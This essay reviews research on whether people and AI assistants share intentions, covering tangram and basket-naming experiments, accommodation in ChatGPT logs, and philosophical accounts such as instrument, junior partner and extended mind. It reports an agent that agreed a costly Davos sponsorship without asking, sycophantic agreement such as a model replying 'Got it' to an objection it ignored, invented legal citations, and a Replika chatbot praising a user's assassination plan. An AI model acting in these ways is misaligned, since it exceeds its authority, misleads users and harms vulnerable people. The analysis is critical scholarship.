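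Some researchers think likeness matters. In *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2024) hold that shared intentionality requires people to have some "protentions" in common. This is the philosopher Edmund Husserl's term for our implicit sense of what is about to happen. If so, two parties could steer each other very effectively without shared intentionality, because they expect different outcomes from the work.

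This is a good objection to relying on constraint alone, but it doesn't support using output similarity instead. The biologist and the assistant could both expect the budget to be ready by Thursday while writing in different styles. Albarracin and colleagues also suggest that people align their expectations through dialogue and interaction, so mutual constraint may be how two parties come to share expectations. Rączaszek-Leonardi and colleagues would add that the parties don't need to share everything they know. To find out how much they share, we could ask the biologist and the assistant separately what each expects the other to do next, and compare their answers with what happens.

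Mutual constraint is therefore best treated as evidence that is harder to produce by imitation than human-sounding words, though it can still be gamed. A model can write "good point, I've fixed that" because people often write it, but it can't correct the budget just by sounding like someone who has corrected it. The biologist can open the spreadsheet and see whether the overheads are gone. She would still need to find out whether the assistant removed them because she was right, for instance by making an equally confident objection that she knows is wrong.

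## What happens when people and models have to adapt to each other?

A false objection would show whether the assistant changes its plan for good reasons, but not whether the assistant and the biologist get better at working together, as people usually do when they repeat a task. Psychologists study this improvement with the referential communication task, in which one partner (the director) describes items so that the other (the matcher) can pick them out, usually over several rounds.

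### Naming the same picture again and again

Clark and the psychologist Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published the classic version in 1986. Their items were tangrams, which are figures made of simple geometric shapes. The figures look vaguely like people or animals but have no standard names. The same figures come up in every round, and the descriptions get shorter. In an example from *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur".

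Psychologists call such a name a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to refer to something. Someone who joined the game late might not know which figure was the dinosaur, and the partners can drop the name if it stops working. Human pairs also become more accurate. *TRACE* (2026) cites tangram games in which their accuracy rose from 78% to 96% over six rounds. Researchers gave the same figures to pairs of models, using five leading models of the time, and found no comparable conventions.

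A pact is a small example of two partners constraining each other. The director's words limit where the matcher looks, and the matcher's questions and mistakes limit what the director can usefully say next. Psychologists disagree about what people need to form a pact. Some think each partner must track what the other knows, while others think simple habits, such as repeating whatever worked last time, are enough. So a model that forms pacts with people would show that it adapts to them, but not necessarily that it shares an intention with them.

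### People, models and mixed pairs

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 models, and mixed pairs. Each pair played 50 rounds with ten tangrams, so each figure came up five times. The partners took turns as director, and after every round both saw which figure the director had meant and which the matcher had chosen. The analysis covered 109 students, though Jones and colleagues don't say how many pairs of each kind there were. Nobody told the students whether their partner was human.

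The researchers also measured how much of a figure's description stayed the same from one block of ten rounds to the next. They divided the number of words the two descriptions shared by the number of different words across both. If "the ice skater with one leg out" becomes "ice skater", the overlap is two words out of seven, or 0.29.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Word overlap |
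|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to about 99% | 58 to 56 | Highest throughout, and about twice the human figure by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

All three kinds of pair improved on every measure. But the mixed pairs were less accurate at the end than the human pairs were at the start, and their descriptions were still about five times as long as the human pairs'.

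People and models tended to describe the figures differently. In human pairs, 68% of the descriptions were analogies, such as "the ice skater". In pairs of GPT-5 copies, only 5% were purely analogical, and the rest mostly described shapes and angles, alone or mixed with an analogy. In some pairs of a person and a model, the person proposed a short name and the model didn't adopt it.

Jones and colleagues also checked whether directors kept more of a description if it had worked the time before. People did, whoever their partner was, and so did GPT-5 when its partner was another copy of itself. When its partner was a person, GPT-5 kept no more of a successful description than of a failed one. This comparison is close to a direct test of influence. It suggests that the model's choices as matcher affected how people described the figures, but that people's choices had little effect on how the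 model described them.

A second experiment tested whether the problem was mainly style. The researchers told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. They compared 39 games between people and this version with 39 between people and the ordinary version, and 32 between two people. Descriptions in games with the instructed version were as short as those between two people, and more accurate than those with the ordinary version. Accuracy and word overlap were still significantly lower than between two people.

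The prompt demanded shorter messages, so they aren't evidence of a pact. It also made GPT-5 seem far more human, with 59% of its partners taking it for a person, compared with 12% for the ordinary version and 84% for real people. The model now responded to success by keeping more of a description that had worked, but evidently that wasn't enough to make it more than a slightly better partner.

When copies of GPT-5 with the human-like prompt played each other, they used short messages and reached high accuracy and overlap. Jones and colleagues had refined the prompt using games between copies, so they had partly selected it for this result. They conclude that the ability to form conventions belongs to a pair, not an individual. That would explain why the same model can do well with a copy of itself and badly with a person.

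### Are the models really forming conventions?

High word overlap between two copies of a model is weak evidence of a pact, because they might have used the same words without interacting. To test for this, Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of GPT-5 models play a tangram game and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs. They then built artificial pairs by combining rounds from two separate games in which the players were describing the same figure at about the same stage, so the players in each artificial pair had similar experience but had not played with each other.

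About one in five turns in the real human games contained wording that both partners used, but such turns were rare in the artificial human pairs. Between copies of GPT-5, nearly every turn contained shared wording, in both the real pairs (97.9%) and the artificial ones (98.2%). The models wrote about eight times as much per turn as people did, so two of them describing the same figure were almost certain to use some of the same words.

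The models' descriptions also stayed long. By the ninth of ten equal parts of a session, people were using about 30% as many content words as at the start, but the models never went much below 90%. The models identified the right figure in 95% of rounds, but failed more often in later rounds, when their shared history should have helped most. However, the researchers ended a game as soon as a model revealed the label on the target figure. The models therefore saw each figure fewer than two times on average, compared with about four for people, and had less chance to shorten their descriptions.

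This weakens the case that the model pairs in Jones and colleagues' experiment formed pacts, but doesn't refute it. Those pairs began at 56% accuracy and ended near 100%, so the copies learned something from playing together. But the measure of overlap favoured the model pairs, because a pair that drops words loses overlap even if it keeps the same name. Two people who shortened a description from seven words to two could have formed a perfect pact and scored 0.29, while two models that repeated a 50-word description would score much higher.

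### Who directs and who matches

The biologist usually tells the assistant what she wants, but sometimes the assistant explains something and she has to follow. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters which of the two leads. LVLMs are large vision-language models, which can process pictures as well as text.

The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to find each one in a set that included several extra baskets. The 89 pairs kept the same roles for four rounds. Partners could write as many messages as they liked, so the matcher could ask questions, which Jones and colleagues' game did not allow. The model was GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning turned off so that it would reply quickly.

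| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 32 | 80%, rising to over 90% | Few words at first, then fewer |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92%, falling to 77% | Three times as many words as human pairs at first, with no decline |
| Person and GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of all at first, with no improvement | The most words and turns in every round |
| GPT-5.2 and person | 17 | 85%, then falling by about 15 points a round | Twice as many words as human pairs at first, with no reliable decline |

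By the third round, one human pair was calling a basket the "scary rodent", and the matcher had supplied some of the words. The researchers contrast this with a dialogue between a human director and GPT-5.2, the matcher, about a basket shaped like a rabbit. In the first round, the person described the rabbit as looking into the camera, and the model asked whether it had "two little feet at the bottom" and a pink nose. In the second, the person mentioned the rabbit's red eyes, and the model asked about the feet again. The person added "with feet" in the third round and by the fourth said only "the front facing rabbit with feet". The model replied that it had placed the rabbit "with red eyes and little feet".

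Zeng and colleagues read this as a person trying to settle on a name with a partner who doesn't notice. The two did influence each other, since the person took up the model's word and the model kept the person's phrase "red eyes". The model's failure was to keep using that phrase after the person had dropped it. Two partners can adopt each other's words without ever settling on a shorter name.

The results were worst when the model directed a person. After the first round, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so even a matcher who understood every word would have put them in the wrong places. Someone working alone could also lose track of a list in this way. GPT-5.2 also kept introducing new words for baskets that the matcher had already identified.

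In one game, GPT-5.2 was the director and described the wrong basket, and the matcher answered that it was "already placed". The model should have treated this as a sign that something was wrong, but it replied "Got it" and said that the basket was correct for the new position. It agreed with the objection without using it to look for its mistake. Some of the people who tried asking questions eventually gave up. Matchers rated how much their collaboration improved at 2.1 out of 5 when the director was the model, and 4.9 when it was a person.

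### Why do mixed pairs struggle?

Poor vision can't be the whole reason models fail to develop shorter descriptions. Copies of GPT-5 reached almost perfect accuracy on tangrams, so they could tell the pictures apart. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) removed the pictures altogether in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*. Their game used the names of everyday objects, and the speaker had to describe each object without saying any part of its name. A speaker with "dustpan" couldn't say "pan". Leading models still failed to shorten their descriptions.

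However, poor vision is a different problem from an unusual way of seeing. Two copies of a model may both describe a figure as "a diamond above two triangles" when a person sees an ice skater. Zeng and colleagues found some evidence that such differences matter even between models. When GPT-5.2 directed Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 92% to 50% over four rounds. When GPT-5.2 was paired with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy started at only 25% or 33%, depending on which model directed. Part of the difficulty may therefore arise between any two partners that see things differently, not only between a person and a machine. But people also see different things in a tangram, and they usually overcome this by asking questions and adjusting.

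Memory is a less likely explanation for the missing pacts. Zeng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 everything the partners had written, and in the other experiment GPT-5 could repeat long descriptions almost word for word. Memory may explain the muddled order of the baskets, if having the record isn't enough to keep track of it. Turning on the model's reasoning seemed to help. With two copies of GPT-5.2 at low, medium or high reasoning, last-round accuracy was 92% to 100%, compared with 77% without reasoning. Zeng and colleagues don't count this as evidence of common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. They are right, but the figures suggest that part of the decline came from how they set up the model. However, they ran each of these conditions only once or twice, and in a single game one misplaced basket changes the score by eight percentage points.

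Better instructions don't seem to be enough. With a simpler prompt, Zeng and colleagues' model pairs still declined from 100% to 75%, and the human-like prompt in the tangram game closed only part of the gap. In *Social Veil*, Xuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one model communicate badly, for instance by using vague pronouns. They told its partner to ask clarifying questions and confirm what it had understood, but this had only a modest effect. These were small or older models talking to each other, so we can't infer much about how the best assistants would cope with a vague user.

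Jones and colleagues found that people wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other, which could keep a pair from settling on short names. It seems more likely that people do this because short messages fail than because they make less effort with a machine. Most of them had guessed that their partner was an AI, but in the second experiment most people took the human-like version for a person, and those pairs still did worse than two people. In older experiments, according to *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), people were more likely to adopt a partner's words if they believed it was a computer, and even more likely if they thought the computer was a basic one, although the basic and advanced systems behaved identically. Believing that the partner is a machine should therefore make people more accommodating about names, at least at first.

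Another explanation is that a model doesn't get tired of writing long messages. People get tired of typing them, and their partners get tired of reading them, so people have a reason to shorten a description to "the ice skater". Developers would have to give a model a reason to do the same.

### Training models to settle on short names

Hua and colleagues tried to supply that reason with examples, taken from 2,000 television scripts, of characters mentioning something at length and later referring to it more briefly. They trained open models to prefer the shorter phrase for a later mention but the full one for a first mention, because a model that was always brief would confuse a partner who hadn't heard the thing mentioned before. In games with sets of four objects, the trained models shortened their messages by up to 26% over six repetitions, and the listener became more accurate. The listener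 was another model, so this shows only one model's influence on another.

Hua and colleagues also had people play the speaker in 200 games without knowing that the listener was a model. Most of these people formed conventions in the usual way, so a person and a model can succeed together when the person names the objects and the model only has to choose among four familiar ones. The success rate is inflated, though, because the researchers excluded the 35.5% of participants whose wording changed the most. They had reason to think that many of those excluded had misread the instructions as requiring them to vary their descriptions.

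Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, reversed the roles and had a model describe pictures to people. They used simulated games between models to train Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small open model from Google, to prefer the shortest of several descriptions that the simulated listener understood. When it played with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over a game, while the listeners' success rose by 16%. For tangrams, the descriptions became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%.

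Training for both success and brevity mattered. A version trained only to succeed wrote slightly longer messages as the game went on, and one trained only to be brief was harder to understand. People also responded faster to the model that formed conventions. This is good evidence that the model influenced its users, who learned what its short names meant, but weaker evidence that users influenced the model, because they could only click on a picture. A model that shortened every description on a fixed schedule might have done nearly as well. The experimenters could test this by having some listeners choose wrongly on purpose and checking whether the model goes back to longer descriptions for them.

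Vaduguru and colleagues showed that a model can lead people to use short names, and Hua and colleagues showed that people can lead a model to do so, each with sets of only four items. Neither study shows that a person and a model can develop a name together by proposing words, rejecting them and reusing parts of each other's suggestions, as the pair with the scary rodent did. Mixed pairs did badly in the experiments where people and models could both contribute, by taking turns or chatting freely. The newest model in those experiments was GPT-5.2, and newer models may do better.

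The biologist would also need her pacts to last for two weeks. Suppose she and the assistant start to call an awkward group of samples "the orphans". In *Private Etymology* (2026), Miki Ueno proposes that an assistant should keep a history of such expressions, including who proposed each one, whether the other party accepted it, and whether its meaning has since changed. The assistant could then use "the orphans" a week later without explanation, or ask her first if the record was unclear. Ueno insists that a word doesn't become shared just because the assistant invented and defined it. The paper includes a small working prototype but no results from users.

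### Does the user do the cooperative work in ordinary conversation?

People rarely use assistants for tasks like basket sorting, so *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) compared 15,881 real conversations between people and ChatGPT with 10,784 between two people. The ChatGPT conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. The others came from Topical-Chat, in which pairs of people discussed various subjects with the help of some reading material.

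They used software to score each message in three ways. The first was how strongly it expressed moral values, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The second was politeness, which they measured with 32 markers in groups including softening words (such as hedges and apologies), emotional language, and "structure" (such as questions, reasons and negations). The third was accommodation, or how closely a message resembled the one before it in vocabulary, use of function words (such as "the" and "of"), markers of rapport, and emotional tone. They compared each user message with ChatGPT's preceding reply, and each ChatGPT reply with the user's preceding request, to look for influence in both directions.

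People and ChatGPT differ in many ways that have nothing to do with cooperation, such as how much they write. To limit the effect of these differences, Mitiaeva and Xiao compared the two parties within each conversation, and found a larger gap between ChatGPT and its users than between two people. ChatGPT produced more moral and emotional language than its users, and the users supplied more of the structure. When two people talked, they contributed almost equally to both. Mitiaeva and Xiao conclude that the assistant produces the signs of cooperation while the human does the cooperative work.

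Their evidence for the last part is weaker than it sounds. Someone who asks for help will ask more questions than the person who gives it, even if both are human, whereas the two people in Topical-Chat had the same role. If a user writes "no, not that one, because the deadline has moved" and the assistant rewrites the timetable in reply, both are doing cooperative work, but word counts would mostly miss the assistant's part. The repairs that Shaikh and colleagues counted are better evidence that users do extra work, because their comparison included people playing the assistant. The basket game adds only a little evidence. Although pairs in which a person directed a model used the most words and turns, the person's descriptions were only somewhat longer than those for a human matcher.

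Mitiaeva and Xiao also found that accommodation fell quickly at the start of both kinds of conversation, then levelled off between people but kept falling between people and ChatGPT. It fell more consistently for ChatGPT than for its users. In vocabulary, though, the decline was more consistent for the second speaker in the human conversations than for ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 kept the highest accommodation, while the later GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o lost the most.

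Some features of a message had opposite correlations in the two settings. When a person hedged or apologised, the next message tended to resemble theirs more, but when ChatGPT did so, the next message resembled its own less. In both settings, giving the other party more say correlated with greater similarity. If these correlations are causal, the assistant would do better to ask the biologist which aim to cut than to apologise for suggesting one.

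But accommodation here means only that each message resembles the one before it, and synergy theorists point out that good partners often do different things. Falling similarity could mean that the partners have stopped adapting to each other, or that they have agreed on what they are talking about and moved on to the task.

### How much do they take up each other's words?

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) also used WildChat but measured something narrower. For each of 100 common nouns, Blevins calculated how much more likely one party was to use the noun just after the other had used it than at other times. A score of 0.10 means the chance rises by ten percentage points. The conversations were in eight languages, and the comparisons with human pairs were in English.

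ChatGPT scored 0.44 for adopting its users' nouns, and users scored 0.14 for adopting ChatGPT's. Two people talking to each other scored between 0.10 and 0.13, whether they were making everyday conversation or one was helping the other with a computer problem. People therefore adopted ChatGPT's nouns about as readily as they adopt each other's, while ChatGPT adopted theirs about three times as readily. The gap between ChatGPT and its users appeared in all eight languages. For function words, which people use largely without thinking, ChatGPT scored about twice as high as its users, whose scores were again close to those from conversations between people.

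This is evidence of influence in both directions, though only over wording. Some of the repetition must come from the topic, since a reply to a question about fungi will probably mention fungi whoever writes it. The topic doesn't explain why ChatGPT repeats nouns so much more than a person giving technical help, but ChatGPT's replies are usually long, which leaves more room for repetition. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

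Blevins found no consistent decline over a conversation. This is compatible with Mitiaeva and Xiao, despite the apparent contradiction, because a party could keep picking up nouns at the same rate while the messages as a whole became less alike in tone. The high score also fits the trouble in the tangram game, since a model can repeat a person's words in its next message and still fail to settle on a name that both will use ten messages later.

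### When the model gives way whatever the reason

Sycophancy is adaptation in one direction, and the imaginary assistant A was an extreme case of it. Blevins's figures don't measure sycophancy, because an assistant can repeat a user's words without giving in to her. If she wants overheads in the budget, for example, the assistant could reply that "the funder's rules exclude overheads", which repeats her word but refuses her request.

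Mitiaeva and Xiao cite a study by Jain and colleagues (2026), whose title says that "interaction context often increases sycophancy" in language models. If so, the biologist should trust the assistant's agreement less after two weeks than on the first day, although she will probably be inclined to trust it more. In that study the influence runs from user to model. Mitiaeva and Xiao suggest a mechanism. They found that the level of accommodation in one message predicted the level in the next about nine times as strongly with ChatGPT as between people, so an assistant that began by going along with a user might continue to do so. But they measured resemblance, not agreement, and a model could agree with its user more over time while sounding less like her. Resemblance was falling in the conversations they studied.

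The "Got it" in the basket game shows that giving way can also be purely verbal, so measuring a user's influence would require looking at what the assistant does as well as what it says.

### Do models change what users think?

The basket game and the training experiment show people learning a model's terms, and the chat logs show users picking up its nouns at about the usual human rate. Blevins also mentions a study of 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o in which users' pronouns gradually became more like the model's, although the other language features it measured didn't follow this pattern. In all these cases the model influenced people's wording, but none of them shows that anyone changed their mind. The biologist may start to write "deliverables" because the assistant does and still think its timetable won't work.

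Ueno describes a 2025 study by Habibi and colleagues of how people and conversational AI systems work out what symbols mean. Participants sometimes changed their interpretation after the AI introduced another association or social context. Others accepted its suggestions only in part, resisted them, or felt that the AI was trying to control the discussion. The AI influenced people's interpretations, which are closer to opinions than vocabulary is, and the resistance suggests that people weren't just giving way.

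A change of interpretation could still be a bad sign if the user would have made it for any suggestion. The biologist could check this by writing down which aim she thinks is weakest, and how sure she is, both before and after she asks the assistant. In some cases the assistant would give its honest assessment, and in others a colleague would have secretly told it to argue for a particular aim. If her opinion changed as much in both cases, the assistant would be influencing her, but she would have no more reason to trust her new opinion than her old one.

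## Is there a weaker relation that fits these conversations better?

The biologist and her assistant change each other's drafts, words and sometimes plans. But the assistant may lose track of what they agreed on, and it is doubtful that it owes her anything. If their two weeks of work together falls short of shared intentionality, one of the weaker relations philosophers have proposed may describe it better.

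### Using an agent as an instrument

She may just be using the assistant, as she uses her spreadsheet, though a spreadsheet doesn't decide how to carry out a task. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued that machines such as self-driving cars have "supervised agency", because they pursue goals themselves while a person watches and can take over. He counted this as a way of acting together, and compared it to a bank robbery in which a child with a gun carries out most of the robbery but the supervising adult bears the responsibility.

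Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that these machines are agents with states that function as intentions, but denies that they act together with anyone. He thinks Gilbert's theory excludes them because only moral agents can have obligations, and Searle's because it treats we-intentions as biological. Bratman's theory is more promising for Nyholm, but it requires the car and the passenger each to intend that *they* drive home. The car only needs to intend to drive to an address, while the passenger intends to use the car to get there. Even if the passenger is in charge and the car fits its plans to her orders, they would still need an intention about what they do together.

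Köhler thinks an instrument can be an agent. People use dogs to find drugs and horses to travel, and we already have rules about who is to blame when such an animal hurts someone. The trainer must train it properly and warn buyers of the risks, and the handler must keep it away from bystanders. Similar rules would work well for the grant application. The company would have to warn the biologist about the assistant's weaknesses, and she would have to check its work.

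But Köhler shows only that many machines can do their jobs without sharing an intention. A car can get you home whatever your reason for going. An assistant that writes with someone for two weeks, however, will do its job badly unless it keeps track of what she plans to write herself, so its job is harder to describe without mentioning what the two are doing. We can also use an agent and act with it at the same time. A shepherd uses a dog to move sheep, and it seems natural to say they move the sheep together. Köhler's description is right when the biologist asks the assistant to put her references in the funder's format, but it is less convincing when they rework the timetable in response to each other's objections.

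### A junior partner

In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) look for something between using a tool and a fully social interaction. They discuss whether future language models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions. We already accept a three-year-old as this kind of partner in baking a cake, even though the child can't plan or shop for it. The minimal accounts of joint action were partly a response to such cases.

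In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby make room for this view by rejecting two theories of agency that would exclude machines. The first comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that nobody can have just one or two beliefs. To intend to pour a cup of coffee, for example, you need to understand what pouring is and that coffee is a liquid, which in turn requires many other beliefs. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants and some animals seem to join in with others without a large, coherent network of beliefs. They also find it implausible that a child jumps from having no intentions to having a full set of connected ones. The second theory is Searle's, which holds that mental states are as biological as digestion. Strasser and Wilby reply that living things may be only one kind of agent.

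Even if both replies succeed, another reason for excluding machines remains, as Strasser and Wilby acknowledge. Bratman requires both parties to intend the end, so two people aren't collaborating on a hollandaise sauce if one is cooking at gunpoint. Strasser and Wilby doubt that any existing machine can intend an end, since designers and users choose its goals. They therefore recommend treating a machine partner as fully rational about means but "completely silent" about ends.

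The biologist could test this description by mentioning that she hopes to leave the university next year, though the grant would commit her to three more years there. A partner that didn't address ends would keep improving the application. If the assistant asked whether she still wanted to apply, it would be reasoning about her ends, though it wouldn't need any of its own. The description may therefore understate what the assistant can do with ends. It also overstates how well the assistant handles means, at least for GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning, which couldn't always keep 12 baskets in order.

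AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, sees no need for the word "quasi" and counts a chatbot as a social agent if it can hold a coherent and relevant conversation for a reasonable time and cope with unforeseen remarks, regardless of what it lacks internally. Conversing this way includes understanding what people imply. If John asks Jane whether she is coming to a party and she says she has to babysit, she means no. AbuMusab cites a study in which GPT-4 interpreted such remarks correctly 84% of the time, compared with 86% to 92% for people. But being able to converse doesn't make someone a partner in anything else, since the biologist could have an excellent conversation with a rival who wants her application to fail.

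"Junior partner" describes the assistant well when the biologist sets the aims and the assistant finds ways to achieve them, provided it really fits its work around hers. Without that condition, the label would also apply to a spellchecker, since that too helps her achieve her aims.

### A game of make-believe

Children playing in a wood might agree that the tree stumps are bears. If a stump is behind a bush, then in their game a bear is there, even if nobody has noticed. The philosopher Kendall Walton calls objects like the stumps props, and *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) applies Walton's account to language models. Mallory thinks a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless but have a meaning in a game in which we pretend that someone is speaking. This make-believe is "prop-oriented", meaning that its point is to tell us about the props. Similarly, someone who says that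 Lecce is in the heel of Italy pretends that Italy is a boot in order to tell you where Lecce is.

Mallory can therefore keep the standard theories of meaning, on which a chatbot's sentences mean nothing, and still explain how people learn from those sentences. People do this by "quasi-testimony", which Mallory compares to learning from a scientific instrument. When the assistant writes that the funder caps travel costs, the biologist pretends that someone has told her so, much as she might say that a thermometer "tells" her the temperature. If the assistant is reliable enough, she can still learn from it that the cap exists.

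*Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) uses make-believe to explain people's feelings towards artificial agents. Krueger and Roberts argue that users imagine such an agent as having a life of its own, including things it does when nobody is interacting with it. This fits a biologist who asks on Monday whether the assistant had a good weekend. She doesn't think it went anywhere, and she would be surprised if it described a trip.

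But she isn't pretending when she arranges a meeting about the budget because the assistant has said the budget will be ready by Thursday. Some users may not be pretending at all. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, describe critics' worry that people who respond to chatbots as if they were real persons may become emotionally dependent or easy to exploit. A fictionalist can reply that people also cry at films they know to be fiction, but filmgoers don't usually act as if the events were real, for example by calling the police when a character is in danger.

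Make-believe therefore explains the biologist's small talk better than the two weeks of work. It also applies more to the assistant's words than to its actions, because when the assistant edits the spreadsheet, it changes the actual budget.

### An illusion of a shared plan

If users aren't pretending, they may be mistaken. In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao (2026) argues that assistants which plan and use tools create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. These assistants adjust to feedback, break the user's goal into steps and keep working on it, so they appear to meet several of Bratman's conditions. Users then check the assistant's work less, as they might with a competent colleague. Yao denies that the assistant has a we-intention or any commitment to its user, and uses Bratman's conditions to find where a user has wrongly assumed a shared plan.

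In one of the cases, a man asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Getting into Davos was his plan, but buying a sponsorship was not. Yao matches different failures to different rules in the law of negligence and defective products:

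| What failed | Yao's case | A version in the grant application | Who may be liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subplans that fit together | The agent agrees to the Davos sponsorship | The assistant orders £9,000 of sequencing to get a firm price | The developer or provider, if nothing made the agent ask first; the user too, if he knowingly let it spend freely |
| Common knowledge | Lawyers file a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT invented | The assistant invents one of the funder's rules | The developer, if the system presented inventions as real sources; the user, if it told her to check and she didn't |
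| Every condition | A companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm without being asked | The assistant drops the application and starts contacting journalists about her research | The developer, for a defective design |

A court would look for the point of failure in the log of messages, approvals and actions instead of working out what the model intended. Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers, under which an agent should ask before doing anything irreversible, expensive or legally significant, show how certain it is and where its information came from, and regularly check that it is still doing what the user wants.

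This is a practical way to assign liability, but it doesn't depend on the claim that the shared plan is an illusion. If a human assistant had bought the sponsorship without asking, we would say that he had exceeded his authority, not that he and his employer had never shared a plan. Yao supports the claim that machines can't truly share one mainly by citing a paper from 2004, long before today's assistants. In the grant application, we can therefore use Yao's conditions to find particular mistakes, such as the biologist's assumption that the assistant would ask before spending money, but they don't show that everything she takes to be joint is an illusion.

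### A real conversation without a second mind

Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, objects to calling these exchanges simulations. A simulated storm gets no one wet, but a computer that multiplies two numbers really multiplies them, and a chess program really plays chess. Denis thinks conversation is more like chess than like a storm. It consists of addressing someone, replying, taking up what they said, disputing it and changing the direction of the discussion. A user and a model can do all this between them. A book may also change a reader's mind, but its text doesn't change in response to her objections.

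In a conversation with a model, each contribution shapes the next. Denis calls this interactional reciprocity, and doesn't conclude from it that the model understands anything or is conscious. Conversations between people usually also have normative reciprocity, in which each party answers for what they have said. Denis thus accepts most of what Fenoglio and Leighton say about commitment, but denies that it makes the conversation with a model any less real. Denis adds that a model can supply "functional otherness", such as an objection the user hadn't thought of, without being another subject.

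It is hard to say how much a conversation requires. Denis relies on work by Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer on how speakers build common ground as they talk. If building common ground is essential, the biologist's exchange about the deadline counts as a real conversation only if the assistant accepts her correction and keeps using the 12th. If it isn't, even the 1960s chatbot ELIZA may have had real conversations, since its replies depended on what people typed and sometimes led them to say more.

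Denis is right about the exchange in which the biologist moves her fieldwork to May because the assistant warns that the sampling sites will be under snow. It would be odd to say that they had only simulated discussing her plan. But this is weak evidence that the application was a joint project, because two people can have a real conversation about an application that only one of them is writing.

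### One extended thinker

All these descriptions treat the assistant as something separate from the biologist. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark (not the psychologist Herbert Clark) and David Chalmers argued that some tools are literally part of their user's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, who wants to visit the same museum, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

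Noller's *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (2025) extends this approach to language models, treating them as part of human agency rather than as agents or mere instruments. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a model is an agent, but they also think it can extend human agency. They call this "midtended" agency because a model that helps someone write is more closely involved in how she forms her intentions than earlier tools were. If they are right, the biologist has no partner to share an intention with, since the assistant is part of how she writes.

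For Clark and Chalmers, a tool counts as part of the mind only if its user trusts it automatically, as Otto trusts his notebook. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that such trust is also the main way people go wrong when working with AI. A person who uses a model well checks its answers, so she is consulting it rather than extending her mind with it. According to the paper, a better fit is the "AI extender", a concept José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold proposed in 2019. AI extenders don't require automatic trust, but they can still leave people dependent on them or weaken the abilities they support.

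An assistant also serves whoever runs it. In an example from the philosopher Robert Clowes, Otto moves his list of favourite places to a free app, which later replaces it with the ten most popular places in the city. Otto keeps following the list without noticing that it is no longer his. The biologist is in a similar position if hidden instructions from the company running the assistant determine which of her ideas are kept in the next draft.

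Many theorists now treat extension as a matter of degree, depending on how easily a person can reach the tool, how long they have used it, how closely it is tailored to them and how much they trust it. The assistant probably counts as part of the biologist's thinking for small matters she has stopped checking, such as the word count. It counts much less when she asks it to find faults in her second aim, because she wants an answer she wouldn't have reached herself. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) cautions that researchers have no settled way to tell an extended mind from useful support or harmful dependence.

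### When a sense of shared reality does harm

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent weeks discussing his plan with "Sarai", his companion chatbot on the app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it said it was impressed. It also called his plan wise and told him he was well trained. After his arrest, a psychiatric assessment found that he had psychosis, with delusions and auditory hallucinations.

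In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) calls Chail's case a distributed delusion. Chail already had the delusion, and it developed further as he talked with the chatbot. The chatbot was both a tool for working out his plan, like a diary that could reply, and a "quasi-Other" that seemed to confirm his view of himself. Osler argues that we misdescribe such cases if we think only of a machine giving someone false information.

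People often rely on others for this kind of confirmation. If you hear a ringing noise, you might ask your partner whether they hear it too, in case it is tinnitus. A chatbot usually has only the user's account to go on. Osler gives the example of asking Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude suggests hiring a lawyer, without questioning whether the vault exists. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), Osler says that even people who encourage our false beliefs have their own connection to the world, whereas a chatbot conversation always centres on the user.

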